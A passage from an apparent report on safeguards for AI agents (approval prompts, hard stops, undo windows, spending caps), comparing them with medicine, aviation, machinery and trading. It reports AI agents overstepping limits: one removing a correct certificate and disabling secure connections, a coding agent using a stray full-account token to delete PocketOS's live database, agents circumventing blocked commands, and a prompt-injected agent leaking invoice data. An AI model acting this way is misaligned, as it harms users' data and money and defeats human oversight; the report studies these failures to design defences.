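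Researchers could test whether rarer prompts help by showing one group a prompt before every action and another group a prompt only before payments and permanent deletions. They would plant the same bad payment in both groups and run the experiment for months, with participants who would lose something if the payment went through.

### A gate that doesn't depend on attention

An approval rule can also do some good by making the agent stop and justify its next action. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are wrongly blamed for a fault. In one of their 365 tasks, a manager says that a website's approved security certificate is causing errors and asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent's records support the certificate, but the facts that would settle the question are on another company's system, which the agent can't access. The agent should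 leave the certificate alone and ask for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement was available, but removed the certificate anyway and disabled the site's secure connection.

Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One blocked rollbacks, deletions and similar actions until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell from 41.9% of runs to 11.9%.

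This is good evidence that a rule limited to irreversible actions can prevent harm. But the experiment measured the behaviour of agents, so it doesn't show whether people decide well when such a rule requires their approval. At the workshop, the person who confirms may be the one who made the false accusation, and she may simply repeat it. Every accusation in the benchmark was also false, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly, and the result doesn't show how often the gate would have delayed a necessary repair.

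A written instruction to demand evidence before undoing finished work did almost as well as the gate in these tests, reducing damage to 13.2% of runs while leaving every tool available. But an agent can lose an instruction in a long session, as Summer Yue's did. The lowest rate, 10.8%, came from a gate that took effect only when the agent already seemed to be accepting the blame or ignoring the evidence. Such a gate would presumably also interrupt people less often.

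### What an approval prompt needs to contain

Some approval prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to spot the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. One agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in that file.

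Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so an approver can spot the fault only by knowing what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

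Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, in one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact inputs, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| All of that, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
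| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement works better than the plain log, because the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half the requests were harmful. They would probably do worse when harmful requests are rare, as for an office manager who sees one fraudulent invoice a year.

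The fuller prompt also takes 17 seconds longer, which costs the workshop about €0.14 at €30 an hour. By the earlier arithmetic on the cost of asking, that is easily worth it for a large payment to a new account, but not for a thank-you note.

More information can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

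An approval prompt has to give people something they can easily check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic jobs, such as choosing between job applicants, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased their trust in the agent, perhaps because a warning suggests someone is keeping watch. The warnings that worked interrupted people and were easy to verify.

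A prompt that reads "Pay invoice?" is nearly useless for checking the timber merchant's invoice. The office manager needs to see the exact amount, the payee's name and the full account number, next to the account number from the last payment. The prompt should highlight any difference between the two account numbers and show whether the bank can recall the money. For a public post, it should show the full text, the page it will appear on and who can see it.

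The software should take these details from the tool call and its own records, not from the agent's description. An agent misled by a false invoice would describe the thief's account as the timber merchant's. The timing of approval requests also matters. The 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) finished their tasks about 14% faster when they could confirm at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred this. For the workshop's files, the software might show the office manager the list before the agent moves anything, then ask again before the agent empties the bin.

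The second request should identify the folder and what she would lose. "Delete these 1,140 files?" is accurate but gives her no reason to refuse. She would be more likely to stop at "Permanently delete 1,140 files from Old Jobs, including 12 staircase drawings? There is no other copy."

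## Hard stops in medicine, aviation, machinery and trading

Even with a well-written prompt, the office manager can still approve the deletion of the drawings. For her, the prompt is a soft stop, a warning or block that the person at the controls can override. A hard stop is a block that this person cannot override. A fixed approval is a hard stop for the agent acting alone, but the office manager can get past it every time with one click, so only a prohibition is a hard stop for both.

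Hospitals, aircraft makers, factories and banks have used both kinds for decades. Their experience can help a provider decide when to ask for approval, when to refuse outright and who should be able to make an exception.

### Medicine

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering software normally warns a doctor who prescribes both. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger control in a randomised trial published in 2010. Their software blocked the order and required the doctor to call the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still place the order by certifying, in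 a deliberately inconvenient way, that the patient needed both drugs.

The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres to either the new block or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist contacted them about the combination. A response counted as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. At the lower rate, the same 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block probably changed about 85 orders.

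It also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None were harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block was so obviously useful that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

The measure of success counted good and bad refusals alike. If a doctor gave up on an antibiotic that a patient needed, the researchers would have recorded a desired response, so the 111 desired responses may include some of the four delays. About 300 patients a year receive both drugs at these hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The main result also measures orders rather than bleeding, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it risked.

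The phone call seems to have mattered. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a milder alert for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors had to respond to the alert before continuing but did not have to call anyone, and it worked no better than the standard passive warning. This weakens the case for fixed approvals, which also usually require a click.

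Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider research on hard stops in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. Their definition of a hard stop includes blocks that only a third party can lift. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but need diligent checks for possible harm, and that unintended consequences are more likely without user testing. In one study they reviewed, clinicians accepted the hard stops well, probably because the alerts were rare.

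Reviews of prescribing alerts in general are encouraging, though the evidence is weak. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies (84%). The share was 89% among before-and-after studies and similar designs, but only 62% among the 13 randomised trials. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. The review also cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US health agency AHRQ, also found fewer medication errors and high override rates.

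Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, use both soft and hard stops. The hospital loads the pump with a list of drugs and their dose limits. Suppose patients usually get up to 10 units of a drug per hour, and the hospital sets a soft limit of 12 and a hard limit of 25. A nurse who enters 15 gets a warning but can confirm the dose, which may be right for an unusually heavy patient. If she enters 100 instead of 10, the pump will not start until she changes the number.

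The hard limit catches a tenfold dosing error, but not a wrong dose within the limits or a correct dose given to the wrong patient. Many pumps can also run without the drug library, so a nurse in a hurry can bypass the limits by not selecting a drug. A hospital that counts only how often the limits trigger would miss these bypasses.

Payments have amounts, so the provider of an AI agent could copy the pump's two limits almost exactly. But hospitals have pharmacists who know the drugs and can answer within minutes. The six-person workshop has no such specialist, and the provider doesn't know whether the workshop ordered the timber.

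### Aviation

Aircraft makers have disagreed about hard stops much as the providers of AI agents have. In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it too far, flying it too fast or loading it beyond 2.5 times its own weight (2.5 g). Some of these limits no longer apply if important sensors or computers fail. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, usually with other warnings, but the pilot can exceed it by using enough force. The crew can also switch off the main flight computers.

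Airbus (2023) argues that flying outside an aircraft's limits can lead to loss of control, which has long been a leading cause of accidents. It says its protections allow the best performance while reducing the risk of overstressing the aircraft or losing control.

A flight test reported in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) gave this some support. The report was written for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that wanted pilots to have final authority. Test pilots flew an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through an emergency climb away from terrain. In the Airbus, they could pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the limit. When the pilots aimed for a particular target, they reached it sooner and more consistently in the Airbus, but neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when they used fixed control inputs.

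The pilots still preferred Boeing's soft limits. Rogers describes this as a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of a situation the designers had not foreseen. Pilots also can't benefit from a hard limit they don't trust. Before the report, no US airline flying these Airbus models followed Airbus's recommended full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent.

The best-known case for letting pilots exceed a limit is China Airlines Flight 006. In February 1985, a Boeing 747SP rolled and fell almost vertically towards the Pacific after an engine failed. The crew pulled an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and regained control at about 10,000 feet. The pull damaged the tail, but a hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented it altogether. Rogers, quoted in Aviation Today (1999), argued that hitting the ground does more structural damage than pulling too many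 g.

This is a case for being able to exceed a limit, but it isn't evidence about the 777's system, because the 747 had conventional controls. Airbus has replied that its protections would have kept the aircraft level. Both sides can be right, since a limit that prevents most dives could still make a rare one harder to survive.

The landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009 offers evidence both for and against hard stops. Geese had disabled both engines of the Airbus A320. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft's stall protection inhibited the captain's attempt to raise the nose just before touchdown. The wings were still about 3.5 degrees short of their maximum angle to the airflow, so the aircraft might have come down more gently without that intervention. But the protection also let the captain pull the stick fully back just above the water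 without any risk of stalling, and everyone on board survived.

In its official report on the accident, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pilots need training on how the computers may weaken pilots' commands near the limit. The FAA (2025) also publishes this finding. People who work with a hard stop should know about it before they encounter it.

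A hard stop can also act on a misleading measurement. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the aircraft kept it locked until sensors detected weight on both main wheels. The plane skimmed over the water with too little weight on its wheels, so reverse thrust stayed locked while the plane used up the runway. Rogers warns that designers who try to prevent pilot error this way may just replace it with errors of their own. Airbus later changed the logic but, as of his report, had not added a manual override.

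Pilots need an override partly because they have seconds to act and nobody to ask. The workshop's agent can usually wait before it pays an invoice, so this reason for an override is much weaker there. However, sensors can measure the angle at which an aircraft stalls, while nothing comparable can check whether a bank account belongs to the timber merchant.

Rogers wanted hard limits that a pilot could override with a button in an emergency. A fixed approval works similarly, since the agent stops by default and a person can let one action through. But a pilot might press that button once in a career, while the office manager approves payments every week and could easily start doing so without thinking.

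### Machinery

A machine guard protects the operator's own hands, yet operators often disable it. Many guards have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. Operators are not allowed to override the interlock in normal work, but they may need only a strip of tape or a spare part for the switch to keep the machine running with the guard open.

Between 2020 and 2022, Germany's accident insurers asked 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, how often machine safeguards are defeated. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, reports an average estimate of 27.2% of machines. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated permanently on 10% of machines and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. The estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%.

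These estimates come from people who chose to fill in a short questionnaire, so the true share could be quite different. According to DGUV, a 2006 survey put the share at 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. The two surveys used different methods, so the lower recent figure is only weak evidence of a decline.

For the earlier project, reported in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied about 200 machines with help from their operators. Workers' reasons for disabling guards included making their work simpler or faster. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. Workers doing these tasks usually have to watch the machine move, which is impossible if it stops whenever the guard is open.

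KANBrief (2012), a German newsletter on safety standards, points out that some machines have no safe way of doing such work. Others have one, but it restricts the worker's view or pace so much that people avoid it. The type of safeguard also matters. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

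Half the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Among firms that tolerated this, 36.8% had had an accident as a result, compared with 17.9% of other firms. Firms with more awkward and dangerous machines may have both more tolerance and more accidents, so better management might not halve the accident rate. The harm is serious either way, with roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022).

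ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, requires designers to consider why anyone would want to defeat them. For each task that people do on the machine, such as setting it up or clearing a jam, the designer checks whether a worker can do it with the guard working, and whether the work would be faster, easier or more visible without the guard.

The designer should first try to remove any motive to defeat the guard, for example by adding a setup mode in which the machine moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a button. If some motive remains, the designer can make the guard's switch harder to defeat by putting it out of reach, using screws that ordinary tools can't undo, or fitting a coded key that is hard to copy.

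Providers of AI agents would also do well to remove pointless approval prompts before hiding the off switch, since many programmers have switched off prompts that got in their way. Removing pointless prompts is the more useful step. For instance, an agent could delete its own temporary files without asking, and ask only before deleting the workshop's drawings.

Working around an approval rule, however, carries different risks from working around a machine guard. An operator who bypasses a saw's guard puts a hand near the blade. If the office manager can't let the agent pay, she can log in to the bank and pay herself, which is no more dangerous than it was before. Giving her bank password to another agent without the restriction would be much worse. Unlike a saw, an agent may also try to get around its own restriction by using another command when one is blocked.

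### Trading

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The software had separate fields for the value of the sale and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

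The trader did check the total, but looked at a field that had lost its outside price data. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct value.

A single window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The other regulator's account, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), reports that 65 were hard blocks, which no individual trader could override, and the rest were soft. The window offered "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without reading the whole list. Citigroup had set a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but without price data the warning said only that the software could not find the total. A last window showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

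| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system started some orders, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was splitting the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. An index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

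The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but they applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. A hard limit on the whole order would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. Citigroup gave the London desk the same limit eleven days after the error, and also cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million.

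Even a $4 billion limit is 69 times the $58 million sale that the trader intended, and an error that turned that sale into $3 billion could have passed it. A hard stop set high enough to allow ordinary business catches only enormous errors, so a bank still needs soft warnings that people will read. The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override many warnings at once without reading them.

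The staff monitoring the trading did little to help. Because of staff leave, the usual desk had handed monitoring over to another team, which did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error.

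An office agent could make a similar slip. If the workshop's agent entered 2,380 as the number of boards instead of the price in euros, the order would come to €95,200 at €40 a board, and a €10,000 limit would stop it. That limit wouldn't stop the fraudulent invoice, because €2,380 is a normal sum for timber. It wouldn't stop a public post either, because a post has no amount to check. Banks also have staff who monitor trades and regulators who investigate failures, while a small workshop may not notice a mistake until the end of the month.

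### Conditions for a good hard stop

Unlike an approval prompt, a hard stop also blocks actions that the user has checked and wants. Let *q* be the share of blocked actions that really are mistakes, *L* the loss from a mistake, and *D* the cost of blocking a correct action. The stop is worth having if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, which is the same as

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

A mistaken machinery deposit costs the workshop €5,000. If blocking a correct deposit costs €200 in delay and phone calls, at least 3.8% of blocked deposits must be mistakes for a hard stop to be worthwhile. If the workshop can get an exception quickly and the cost falls to €20, 0.4% is enough. A hard stop on every deposit would miss both thresholds, because only one deposit in a thousand is wrong. A stop that blocked only deposits to accounts the workshop had never paid before might meet them. Keeping false alarms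 low therefore depends mostly on choosing a narrow trigger. In Strom's trial, the harm from a delay, *D*, could have been a blood clot or an untreated infection, which is why four delays mattered so much.

The limit also has to be clear enough for software to check and for users to know in advance. Two named drugs, 2.5 g and €10,000 are clear enough, but "anything irreversible" isn't, given how often Sufi's review changed the draft labels on real tools. A clear limit can still fail if the measurement behind it is misleading, as in Warsaw, or missing, as at Citigroup. A payment agent that can't work out the total should probably stop and report the problem. It shouldn't offer a button to override a warning that doesn't show the amount.

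Legitimate exceptions need a quick way to get approved, but it is hard to judge how much effort approval should take. Requiring a phone call was too slow for four patients, and a trader who received 711 warnings could too easily override them with one click. If the timber merchant's bank details change, a sensible rule would require the user to call the merchant on the number from an old invoice before paying. The call takes a few minutes and checks that the new account belongs to the merchant, which typing "I confirm" does not.

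Somebody should also be accountable for granting exceptions and reviewing the limit. In a hospital, this can be a pharmacist. At the workshop, it could be the owner, who would approve any payment above €10,000 and see a record of past exceptions. He did not prepare the payment, so he is less likely to repeat the office manager's mistake. But he needs a deputy when he is away, or staff will soon find a way to make payments without his approval.

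A sole trader has no colleague to approve exceptions to a hard stop. If the provider lets him approve his own, the hard stop becomes a soft one. Otherwise, the provider's staff would have to judge his payments, perhaps at night, knowing little about whom he owes money. Waiting periods and locked storage, which cloud companies use to protect data, avoid this problem because nobody has to judge the request.

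## Undo, delay and limits as alternatives to approval

If a sole trader can undo his agent's mistakes, he has less need for someone to approve its actions. Interface designers made this argument against warnings long before AI agents existed. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, wrote a first law of interface design that said a computer must not harm a user's work, according to UXmatters' *First Do No Harm* (2009). He also observed that people get so used to clicking "OK" that they click it when they should cancel. A workable undo would help with these errors, as Salon (2000) explains.

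His son Aza turned the idea into a rule for designers in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart. He thought louder warnings would fail because people dismiss them even faster. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, but players concentrate on the typing and forget to ask whether they should delete the character. He preferred Gmail's method of deleting an email at once and showing a link to restore it.

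Platt's claim in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that confirmation boxes are "completely ineffective" is too strong, because people in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's tasks. The article reports no experiments, though the coding testers who refused only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts fit its argument well.

Both Raskins were thinking of a person at a keyboard. When one reader of the article worried about storage, another replied that the software need only remember the last action, because people almost always notice a wrong deletion within a second or two. That may be true when someone deletes a file by accident, but if the workshop's agent tidies the shared drive at night, nobody is watching, so undo has to remain available until somebody notices the mistake.

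The earlier formula for approvals can be adapted to undo. An undo window reduces losses by *p* × *r* × (*L* − *u*) on average, where *p* is again the probability of a mistake and *L* the loss if nobody corrects it. The new terms are *r*, the chance that somebody notices the mistake before the window closes, and *u*, the loss from disruption and repair. Undo therefore depends on whether the mistake becomes obvious in time, rather than on how carefully a person reads at the moment of approval.

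### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customer records. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it had trouble with a login credential and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the volume and the live database stored on it.

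The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too, leaving PocketOS with a copy that was months old. Some rental companies could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that when PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

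The disruption lasted about 30 hours before Railway recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back and that the command had only made the backups look unavailable.

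Early reports of permanent loss were therefore wrong. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident catalogue entry, lists "significant data loss". Still, nobody at PocketOS could restore the database during those 30 hours, or knew that anyone else could, so the deletion was irreversible for the people who needed the data until the right person at Railway heard about it.

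Railway already had a better safeguard. When somebody deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, Railway kept the data for 48 hours. But when a script or agent sent the same command through the programming interface, or API, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

Another customer had already deleted the wrong volume through Railway's API. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on Railway's support forum on 13 April, describes a database with two volumes attached, only one of which the customer had meant to delete. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

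After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour soft delete to the API, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also began to delay backup deletion.

### Whether an approval would have done more

Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete on its own, such as a reply to a text message. This could have prevented the outage. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so a request to approve deleting the live database would have come as a surprise, and the recipient would very likely have read it carefully.

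The wording of the approval message would have mattered, however. Railway's API identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". If the message had shown only that string, and the agent had said it was clearing test storage, the programmer might well have agreed. The approval request would also have needed to come from Railway. Railway could have stopped the deletion whichever program requested it, whereas Cursor would have had to detect the danger in a general-purpose web command.

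A soft delete would still have taken the database offline, but Crane could have restored it, probably within minutes, without help from Railway. Customers complain quickly when a booking system is down, so *r* is close to 1. A soft delete would also have saved the customer who picked the wrong volume and would probably have approved the deletion if asked. Automated scripts can carry on as before, since nobody has to answer a prompt.

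If Railway could have only one of soft delete and approval, soft delete looks like the better choice. It works for a wider range of mistakes and doesn't depend on someone reading a message carefully. But companies rarely delete live databases, so Railway could also require approval for those deletions without causing much approval fatigue.

A limit on the agent's access would have done more than either. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it. The command would have failed with a token for the test environment alone. The token the agent found gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose.

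Soft delete also covers only the operations its designers anticipated. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes losing a firm's bookings, customer list and financial records to a command run inside the database. The volume was never deleted, so soft delete had nothing to restore, and the customer had set up no backups. The customer complained that Railway's account of PocketOS gave the impression of more protection than Railway offers. According to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, soft delete doesn't cover wiping a volume either. An agent can therefore destroy the same data without deleting the volume.

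Forty-eight hours is also short. According to a reply in another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway emails a restoration link to the customer's administrators. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the link expires at six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back in the office.

### Waiting periods that customers cannot waive

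Amazon and Microsoft make some delays compulsory, particularly for encryption keys. If a key is lost, nobody can read anything encrypted with it. Customers of Amazon's key service must therefore schedule a key's deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, and they can cancel at any time before then. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the wait is 30 days if the customer doesn't specify one, and an administrator can narrow the permitted range.

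The key stops working during the wait, so if a forgotten program still needs it, the program fails while the customer can still cancel. The customer can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. This delay is designed to provide new information, which is when a delay is most useful, as in Arrow and Fisher's forest example.

It does not catch every use. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half for encrypting messages and a private half for reading them. AWS warns that people who hold the public half can keep using it with no sign that anything has changed. Nobody can read the messages they send once the private half is gone.

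Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores keys and passwords, has a similar rule. Customers have been unable to turn off its soft delete since February 2025, according to the security company Trend Micro. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that someone with enough permission can still "purge" a deleted vault early. To prevent this, the customer must turn on purge protection, a separate setting.

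Amazon also sells a storage lock for ordinary files, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes its two modes. In "governance" mode, a customer can give some users permission to remove the lock. In "compliance" mode, even the root user, the login with full control of the account, cannot delete a locked file or shorten the lock.

| Protection | How long it lasts | Who can delete the data sooner |
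|---|---|---|
| Railway's soft delete for volumes | 48 hours | No customer |
| Amazon's wait for encryption keys | 7 to 30 days | No customer |
| Azure Key Vault's soft delete | 7 to 90 days, fixed when the customer creates the vault | Anyone with permission to purge |
| Azure Key Vault with purge protection | The same | Nobody, including Microsoft |
| Amazon's storage lock, governance mode | As long as the customer chooses | Users with special permission |
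| Amazon's storage lock, compliance mode | As long as the customer chooses | Nobody, unless the customer closes the whole account |

Compliance mode protects backups well from an agent that has obtained the owner's password, but locking a file is itself irreversible. Railway's customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, gives a price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month for one kind of storage. At that price, an agent that locked 10,000 gigabytes of the wrong files for ten years would cost the owner $18,000. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, points out that even Amazon's support staff cannot remove locked files. An agent should therefore ask before it locks anything.

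### Recoverable deletions, payments and posts

Developers can build similar protections around an agent. A snapshot tool such as Rubrik's saves copies of files and databases so that the owner can restore earlier versions. IT Brew describes two simpler methods. One consultant had an agent put new records in a temporary folder, where an employee could undo a mistake before it overwrote a good record. Avinash Rajeev of the accounting firm PwC recommends leaving critical steps to ordinary scripts, which can save an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

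Developers can also stage changes. Railway collects a user's changes to a project, shows how they differ from the current version, and applies them only when the user clicks a button. The user still has to approve the changes, but can do so once for the whole set and can easily drop any of them first.

None of these methods works equally well for the workshop's three jobs.

| Method | Old files | Timber invoice | Opening hours |
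|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot or soft delete | Restores the drawings until the copy expires | Restores the workshop's accounts, but not the money | Restores the old page, but not what customers have read |
| Staged change | A list of files to review | A draft payment at the bank | A draft post |
| Delay | The files stay in the bin for 30 days | The bank pays tomorrow, and the office manager can cancel until then | The post appears in an hour |
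| Limit | No more than 50 files a day | No more than a fixed sum per payment and per month | No more than one post a day |

Undo is most useful for deletion, but its value depends on how long deleted files are kept. If someone at the workshop needs an old drawing about once every 90 days, at random, people would notice about 28% of mistaken deletions in time with a 30-day bin and about 63% with a 90-day bin. Both figures are better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the coding testers caught, and neither bin requires anyone to read a prompt. Sending the owner a weekly list of the bin's contents might help catch more mistakes.

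The only dependable way to undo a payment is to cancel it during a delay before the money leaves. But unlike a payment awaiting approval, a scheduled payment goes out if the office manager does nothing. Nothing stops working during the delay to warn her, as it would if a program lost its encryption key, and the real timber merchant may take weeks to complain that he has not been paid. A one-day delay alone is therefore weak protection against a false invoice, but it is more useful if the bank or the agent's software checks the payee during that day.

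A spending cap instead limits *L*, the possible loss. In the earlier example, one payment in a thousand was wrong and a request for approval cost €0.50. If the office manager catches 90% of mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds about €556, so the workshop could sensibly let its agent make smaller payments without asking. If she checks carelessly and catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about €3,700.

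The cap has to cover a whole period as well as each payment. A thief who learned of the €556 limit could send ten invoices for €500 each. A monthly cap of €2,000 on payments without approval would limit the total loss. Ideally the bank would enforce it, for example by giving the agent a separate account holding €2,000, so that an agent that ignored its instructions could not spend more. The €2,380 timber invoice would still need the office manager's approval.

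Delaying a post gives the office manager a last chance to spot a mistake. Email programs do the same when they hold a message for a few seconds after the sender clicks "Send". One of Aza Raskin's readers objected that people use email for urgent business and would resent any delay. An hour's wait would do little harm to a post about next month's opening hours, but it could defeat the purpose of a post saying the workshop is closed today because of a burst pipe. Limiting the number of posts also helps little, since a single post can reveal a customer's alarm code.

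### Finding the way back before acting

An agent's software can also work out how to reverse an action before taking it. *POLAR*, the guard from October 2026 that scores actions by their reversibility, searches a list of inverse and compensating actions for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action. A person writes the list for each field of work. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the score to zero. In the main tests, *POLAR* refused any change that had no such sequence or scored below 0.80.

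The researchers tried it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and company, and scored them from 0 to 1 according to whether the agent completed its task. The average score rose in only eight combinations. In the airline tests, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones.

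In the shop, the score fell for five of the six models. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. The guard blocked it from processing returns of delivered goods 150 times and from making exchanges 103 times, though many of those customers may simply have wanted to send something back.

Even the gains in the airline tests may have little to do with the recovery plans. In a separate test with one of the smaller models, the researchers removed every rule that could supply a plan for the airline, so the guard refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent apparently does better on these tasks when something stops it from changing bookings.

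The researchers never carried out the recovery plans, so nobody knows how many would have worked. They also didn't label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the scores don't measure how much damage the guard prevented. The researchers acknowledge both gaps in the paper.

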